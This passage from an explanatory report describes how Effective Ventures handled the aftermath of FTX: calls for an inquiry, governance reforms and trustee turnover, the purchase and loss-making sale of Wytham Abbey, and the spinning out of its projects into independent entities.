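In November and December 2022, EV itself required staff and trustees to get central approval for any public statement about FTX. The lawyers had reason to worry, because the FTX estate could have used a careless remark against every project in the charity. But MacAskill, one of the people who knew Bankman-Fried best, stayed quiet partly to protect an investigation, and EV then kept the investigation's report private.

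### Calls for a wider inquiry

Some effective altruists wanted an independent investigation soon after FTX's collapse. Tyrone-Jay Barugh argued in *CEA EV OP RP should engage an independent investigator* that it should begin quickly, because delay would give anyone who had known about the fraud more time to hide evidence.

The calls increased in 2024. Rebecca Kagan, a former EV US board member, wrote in *Quick update on leaving the board of EV* that she had resigned over serious disagreements with the board and the movement's leaders about their conduct before and after the crisis. In her view, some leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried and promoted him. Rob Bensinger asked in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* why the movement had not examined its biggest disaster. He first described EV's investigation as a narrow one into legal risk, but later said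 he might have overstated how narrow it was.

One commenter under Kagan's post doubted that an inquiry would teach anyone much about preventing fraud. The commenter argued that a bank that relied on its executives hearing rumours would have terrible fraud controls, and that it should improve those controls rather than try to get executives to listen better. Others replied that first-hand reports of dishonesty from former colleagues were much stronger evidence than rumour. They also wanted to know whether any leader had suspected Bankman-Fried and backed him anyway because of his money.

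Another commenter asked why charities should have spotted a fraud that FTX's professional investors had missed. One answer was that investors have less reason to look for it. They lose the same money whether a company is fraudulent or just fails, while a charity that accepts stolen money may also have to return it and explain itself to a regulator. Before taking very large gifts, charities could ask for basic outside checks, such as whether a company keeps its customers' money separate from its own.

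Zachary Robinson, who had run EV US since January 2023 and became head of CEA in early 2024, at first said he would respond when he had time to do it properly. By October 2024 he had decided against another investigation. He thought it would depend on people with legal or reputational reasons to stay silent. An investigator might get them to talk by promising anonymity, but would then have to leave out the details that could persuade sceptics. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

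This is a reasonable case against trying to reconstruct everything that happened between the movement and FTX. It is less persuasive on smaller questions, such as what the EV UK board discussed before accepting FTX's grants. Answering those would mainly require the charity's own records and a few people's recollections.

### New rules and a new board

EV changed its management and staffing while these arguments went on. When FTX failed, EV UK had no chief executive, and a board of volunteers took the main decisions. EV UK appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive on 16 November 2022, five days after the bankruptcy, and Rob Gledhill took over in January 2024. The scheme of delegation dates from early 2023. EV also hired more experienced finance staff and a full-time legal team. When FTX collapsed, EV UK's only in-house lawyer had been in the job for about four months.

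EV UK now has rules that address the problem the Commission identified. Its legal team keeps a register of conflicts of interest. New trustees sign a declaration of their interests and must report any new conflict, according to Effective Ventures' 2023 accounts. Every board meeting opens with a request for disclosures, and every written resolution requires them too.

EV now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson thought this process would probably still have missed the fraud. The database EV uses relies mainly on legal cases and published reports of misconduct, and Bankman-Fried had a very good public reputation until November 2022. EV also now gives more weight to judgements about a donor's character, which might have made the 2018 warnings count for more.

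The board changed completely. The dates below come from Effective Ventures' 2024 accounts and two earlier sets. A dash means the trustee was still serving on 30 June 2024.

| EV UK trustee | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Before July 2021 | 11 February 2023 |
| Nick Beckstead | 1 July 2021 | 23 August 2023 |
| William MacAskill | Before July 2021 | 21 September 2023 |
| Tasha McCauley | 1 July 2021 | 14 March 2024 |
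| Claire Zabel | Before July 2021 | 28 March 2024 |
| L. Quirk | 23 May 2023 | – |
| Eli Rose | 9 February 2024 | – |
| J. Winchell | 9 February 2024 | 20 March 2024 |
| P. Gruban | 20 March 2024 | – |

Trustees were replaced so slowly that for more than three months, between Cotton-Barratt's departure and Quirk's arrival, only Zabel and McCauley could take part in decisions about FTX. One of them worked for EV's largest funder. At the end of its report, the Commission warned charities in general that conflicts of interest are more likely on small boards.

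EV found it hard to recruit replacement trustees. The work was unpaid and unusually heavy, and for many months the boards met for an hour twice a week. Candidates also couldn't see the confidential legal advice before they joined. EV looked for more operational experience than before and let project leaders raise objections to finalists. By the time Rose and Gruban arrived, the board had decided to release the projects and wind the charity down.

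## Selling Wytham Abbey and releasing the projects

To wind down, EV UK had to sell its property and find new legal homes for its projects. Its largest asset was Wytham Abbey, a Grade I-listed manor house built near Oxford in 1480. EV UK bought it on 1 April 2022 for about £14.9m and sold it in November 2025 for £6m.

### Why EV UK bought a manor house

The idea came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a trustee. He had been to very good workshops at Oberwolfach, a German research centre for mathematics, where visitors can think about ideas while someone else deals with rooms and meals. He wanted something similar for people working on what matters most in the world.

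Cotton-Barratt looked for houses with at least 20 bedrooms within about 50 minutes of Oxford and found three for sale, including Wytham Abbey. The other two would have cost about £6m and £9m, but each needed building work that could have taken years and cost millions. Wytham was larger, at about 27,000 square feet, and had several rooms that could hold more than 40 people. He thought running it would cost roughly as much as hiring venues. The main hope was that a ready-made venue would lead to good workshops that nobody would otherwise have organised.

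Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, and none of it came from FTX. It says its two grants, totalling £17.3m, covered the purchase, renovation and running costs. Cotton-Barratt and his wife also committed to covering a small part of the costs, to show that they had something at stake.

Claire Zabel, who assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained her reasoning in a reply to *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey*. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, and many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Funders also seemed to have more money than good projects at the time, so the team was experimenting with approving proposals that were ready to go. Because EV UK could resell the house, Zabel's team estimated that the real cost was in the low millions and thought EV UK was unlikely to lose most of the investment.

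### The "castle"

EV UK did not announce the purchase. *The New Yorker* mentioned it in August 2022, but many effective altruists first heard about it from a tweet in early December, about three weeks after FTX failed. Cotton-Barratt had planned to publicise the abbey once it was ready to take bookings.

People were understandably upset, because effective altruists ask donors to compare charities by how much good each pound does, and one of their own charities had bought a stately home. Defenders replied that country houses often serve as conference venues in England, and that EV UK had bought an asset it could resell. One critic pointed out that Cotton-Barratt's explanation would have read much the same if the house had cost £1.5m or £150m.

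Others objected that Zabel had assessed the grant for Open Philanthropy while sitting on the board of the charity that received it. A charity manager in the same discussion was "astounded" and thought Open Philanthropy could easily have given the job to someone else. Another commenter called the conflict fairly mild, because Zabel had nothing to gain personally and her knowledge of EV UK was useful to the funder. That commenter may be right about her motives, but the grant depended on an assumption about resale value that an assessor with no tie to EV UK might have tested harder.

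### Why the funder wanted it sold

EV UK held about 30 events at the abbey in the year to June 2023. It got planning permission to use the house as a residential conference centre that July, according to the sale listing on Zoopla. In early 2024, Effective Ventures' *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* said that the venue would close when its funding ran out at the end of April, and that the board had decided to sell after hearing from its major donors.

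Open Philanthropy had agreed with EV in advance that it could ask for a sale if the venue proved not cost-effective enough. By 2024 it had raised its standard for cost-effectiveness. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022 and then recovered about half of that loss (Berger 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). It had also expected FTX's Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. Without that money, better projects were looking for funding, and Open Philanthropy had to weigh the abbey against them.

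Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, judged that the abbey saved some events the cost of hiring a venue, made others possible, and probably improved the conversations at both. He concluded that these benefits clearly did not justify its past running costs under the new standard, though they comfortably would have under the old one. It was less clear whether future events would meet the new standard.

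Some rough arithmetic supports him. EV UK spent £964,251 from the abbey's restricted fund in the year to June 2024, according to Effective Ventures' 2025 accounts. The venue was open for ten months of that year. If it hosted events at the previous year's rate, each event cost nearly £39,000, not counting the money tied up in the building. A commenter on the sale guessed that putting up 25 people in Oxford for four nights would cost about $20,000. Meeting rooms and food would add to that, but the abbey still does not look cheap by comparison.

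Habryka, who had also questioned EV's FTX figures, thought the real reason for the sale was embarrassment. He argued that EV and Open Philanthropy were protecting their reputations at the expense of doing good, and that other unpopular projects would now be easier to attack. Daniel replied that public relations was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three, and that it mattered mainly because some groups might not want to hold events at the abbey. But Berger said he regretted not objecting to the original grant, because he had not foreseen that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt people who had nothing to do with it.

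Both accounts can be true. Daniel also said that if the numbers had been better, he would have spent more time on the wider reputational damage, and might still have advised against more funding. So the abbey would probably have closed without the embarrassment, but embarrassment alone might have stopped Open Philanthropy from saving it.

### How much the abbey lost

EV UK first asked for roughly what it had paid:

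| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Purchase | About £14.9m |
| May 2024 | First guide price | £15m |
| Spring 2025 | Reduced guide price | £12m |
| August 2025 | Final guide price | £5.95m |
| November 2025 | Sale | £6m |

The sale price comes from EV UK's accounts. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) gives £5.95m, so EV UK may have rounded up.

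EV UK lost about £8.9m, or 60%, of the purchase price. Its 2025 accounts show a slightly smaller loss of £8,593,798, because accountants measure a write-down from an asset's current book value. The abbey had cost EV UK £15.05m, including some costs beyond the purchase price, and EV UK had already deducted £0.45m for depreciation. It then wrote the abbey down from £14.59m to £6m.

The project as a whole cost the funder more. Open Philanthropy put in £17.3m and EV UK got £6m back, so roughly two years of events cost about £11.3m, or close to £190,000 per event even at 30 events a year. Zabel's team had expected a cost in the low millions.

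### Did EV sell too quickly?

Some effective altruists thought that EV could have saved millions by waiting, and that it sold in a hurry to escape the bad publicity. Effective Ventures (2025) replied that it had cut the price on the advice of property experts at Savills and Knight Frank because the market for country estates had weakened, and that keeping the property would have meant speculating on prices instead of funding its projects.

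EV UK had the house on the market for 18 months and asked at least £12m for much of that time, but nobody paid it. The last cut may have been too steep, because EV UK halved the guide price within a few months and could have missed a buyer at £8m or £9m. But a house priced far below its value usually attracts competing bids, and the abbey sold for about its guide price.

Waiting would also have cost money. EV UK moved £279,816 from its central funds to cover the abbey's running costs in the year to June 2025, when the house stood empty. If £6m could have earned 4% elsewhere, EV UK would also have lost £240,000 a year in income. The price would have had to rise by nearly 9% a year for EV UK to break even.

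A weak property market probably explains only part of the loss. EV UK sold another freehold that year, probably Lakeside, its accommodation in Oxford, for at most £1.28m, about 12% below its book value of £1.45m. The abbey's value fell much further, most likely because few people want a huge listed house with high upkeep and because EV UK paid too much for it in 2022, which would mean that most of the loss predated the decision to sell.

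Habryka had predicted that the house would stand empty for years or sell at a huge loss, and he was largely right. He would have kept the venue open until it sold. But on the figures above, running the abbey cost nearly £900,000 a year more than leaving it empty, and the main funder no longer thought the events were worth it.

### Where the money was to go

EV first said it would give the proceeds, after selling costs, to high-impact charities. On 3 May 2024 it added that some would go towards its own general costs, because it considered itself a high-impact charity too. Donors could fairly be irritated by this, but Zabel had already said in 2022 that any sale proceeds would become general funding for EV and replace some future grants from Open Philanthropy and others.

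EV UK needed the money, as it had only £62,563 in free reserves at the end of June 2025, after spending £4.4m on central support that year. When the sale went through, EV repeated that the proceeds would go to high-impact charities, including its own operations, but did not say how it would divide them.

### The decision to break up

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to move all its projects into independent legal entities and take on no new ones. They said this would best serve the charity's purposes, but did not explain why in the accounts.

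Giving What We Can said it wanted a structure and board that fitted its own mission, more control over its costs, and governance that outsiders could understand more easily. It also wanted to manage its own legal and reputational risks, which is understandable after FTX.

The trustees made the decision in the month EV settled with the FTX estate, and the two may be connected. If EV UK had moved its money into new charities while the estate still had a claim, it could have appeared to be hiding assets from creditors.

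Each project that becomes independent has to pay to replace EV's central services. CEA planned to hire its own finance, legal and staff-support teams. Open Philanthropy paid $460,000 towards the British side of CEA's move and made a separate grant to EV US, according to its *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs* (2024).

### How a spin-out works

A spin-out is the transfer of a project from EV to a legal entity of its own. The new entity has to take over each part of the project from EV:

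- **Staff.** Under British employment law, contracts normally pass to the new employer on the same terms. Staff on work visas also need the new employer to be a licensed sponsor.
- **Money.** Restricted funds stay restricted, so EV UK can pass them on as a grant for the same purpose. In the year to June 2025 it gave £4,908,020 to Giving What We Can's new British charity and £305,889 to Non-trivial. Those two payments made up 39% of all EV UK's grants that year.
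- **Leases.** EV UK handed over one lease during that year and another soon afterwards. Its future rent commitments fell from £3.47m to £55,261.
- **Intellectual property, contracts and data.** Giving What We Can's list included its brand, website, databases and donation platform.

80,000 Hours announced in December 2023 that it would leave Effective Ventures, and completed the separation on 31 March 2025. It said it had set up two British entities. 80,000 Hours Limited, a non-profit company, runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service. 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. Each has its own board, and one person sits on both.

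80,000 Hours did not say why it wanted two entities. The split may let the project offer British donors tax relief through the charity and act more freely through the company, which is not a charity. The charity's trustees also have some power over the company, because they control the name and material it uses.

### Who has left

The last column shows how much of each project's money EV UK still held on 30 June 2025. The dates come from the projects' announcements and EV UK's 2024 and 2025 accounts.

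| Project | Left EV | Still in EV UK's funds |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 1 February 2024 | Nothing |
| Giving What We Can | 31 August 2024 | £76,670 |
| GovAI | 15 November 2024 | Nothing |
| Forethought | 28 February 2025 | £153,495 |
| 80,000 Hours | 31 March 2025 | £994,653 |
| Non-trivial | 11 April 2025 | £118,093 |
| BlueDot Impact | No date in the accounts; probably 2024 | Nothing |
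| EA Funds | Merged into CEA on 1 July 2025 | £3,820,852 |
| CEA | Still in EV UK in January 2026 | £6,181,676 |

The BlueDot date is an inference from the project's finances. EV UK spent £539,487 on BlueDot in the year to June 2024. The following year, the project's fund received no new income, and EV UK spent the £24,443 left in it.

Giving What We Can reported some benefits soon after leaving, including faster processing of donations made by bank transfer, shares or cryptocurrency. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has taken much longer to leave. In *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*, from early 2024, it estimated that the move would take 12 to 24 months because it was EV's largest project and had many connected programmes. Two years later, EV UK's trustees signed accounts that still included CEA among the charity's projects.

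### What is left of EV

EV UK had planned to wind down in "2025 or beyond", but its 2025 accounts, which the trustees signed on 29 January 2026, gave the date as "2026 or beyond". The trustees expected the remaining spin-outs to finish in the coming year. EV UK filed those accounts on 13 February, according to Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)*, and the next set is due in spring 2027. It was still a registered charity in July 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation*.

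EV UK employed an average of 68 people in the year to mid-2025, down from 109. CEA and EA Funds accounted for 86% of its restricted money. It spent £37.5m that year against an income of £12.1m, but £8.6m of the spending was the abbey's write-down and another £5.2m was the two grants to departing projects.

EV UK's accounts give no closing date for EV US, which was still active in the year to June 2025. In that year, EV US gave EV UK £1,071,421 and received £1,750,000 from it.

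### How independent are the projects?

The projects that have left are now legally separate, which fixes the biggest problem FTX exposed, because they no longer share each other's debts or investigations.

Releasing the projects does much less to reduce their reliance on Open Philanthropy. EV could legally have refused to sell the abbey, but as one commenter pointed out, it would then have damaged its relationship with its main funder and had to find the venue's running costs elsewhere. A project with its own board will face much the same choice if most of its money comes from Open Philanthropy. Separate projects may find it easier to attract other donors, who no longer have to trust the whole umbrella, but that will take time.

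The new boards also draw on a small group of people. When 80,000 Hours became independent, its charity's three trustees were EV's general counsel, who was about to join CEA, and the chief operating officers of CEA and Longview. CEA's chief operating officer, a former EV board member, also sat on the five-seat board of the 80,000 Hours company, as did a member of Open Philanthropy's staff. The other three board members came from elsewhere, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the company looks more independent than the charity, which owns the company's name.

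Unlike the rest of the break-up, the EA Funds merger brings projects together. CEA now also runs one of the movement's main sources of grants. Some applicants for those grants will probably also depend on CEA for other support, so CEA will need strong rules on conflicts of interest when it has its own board.
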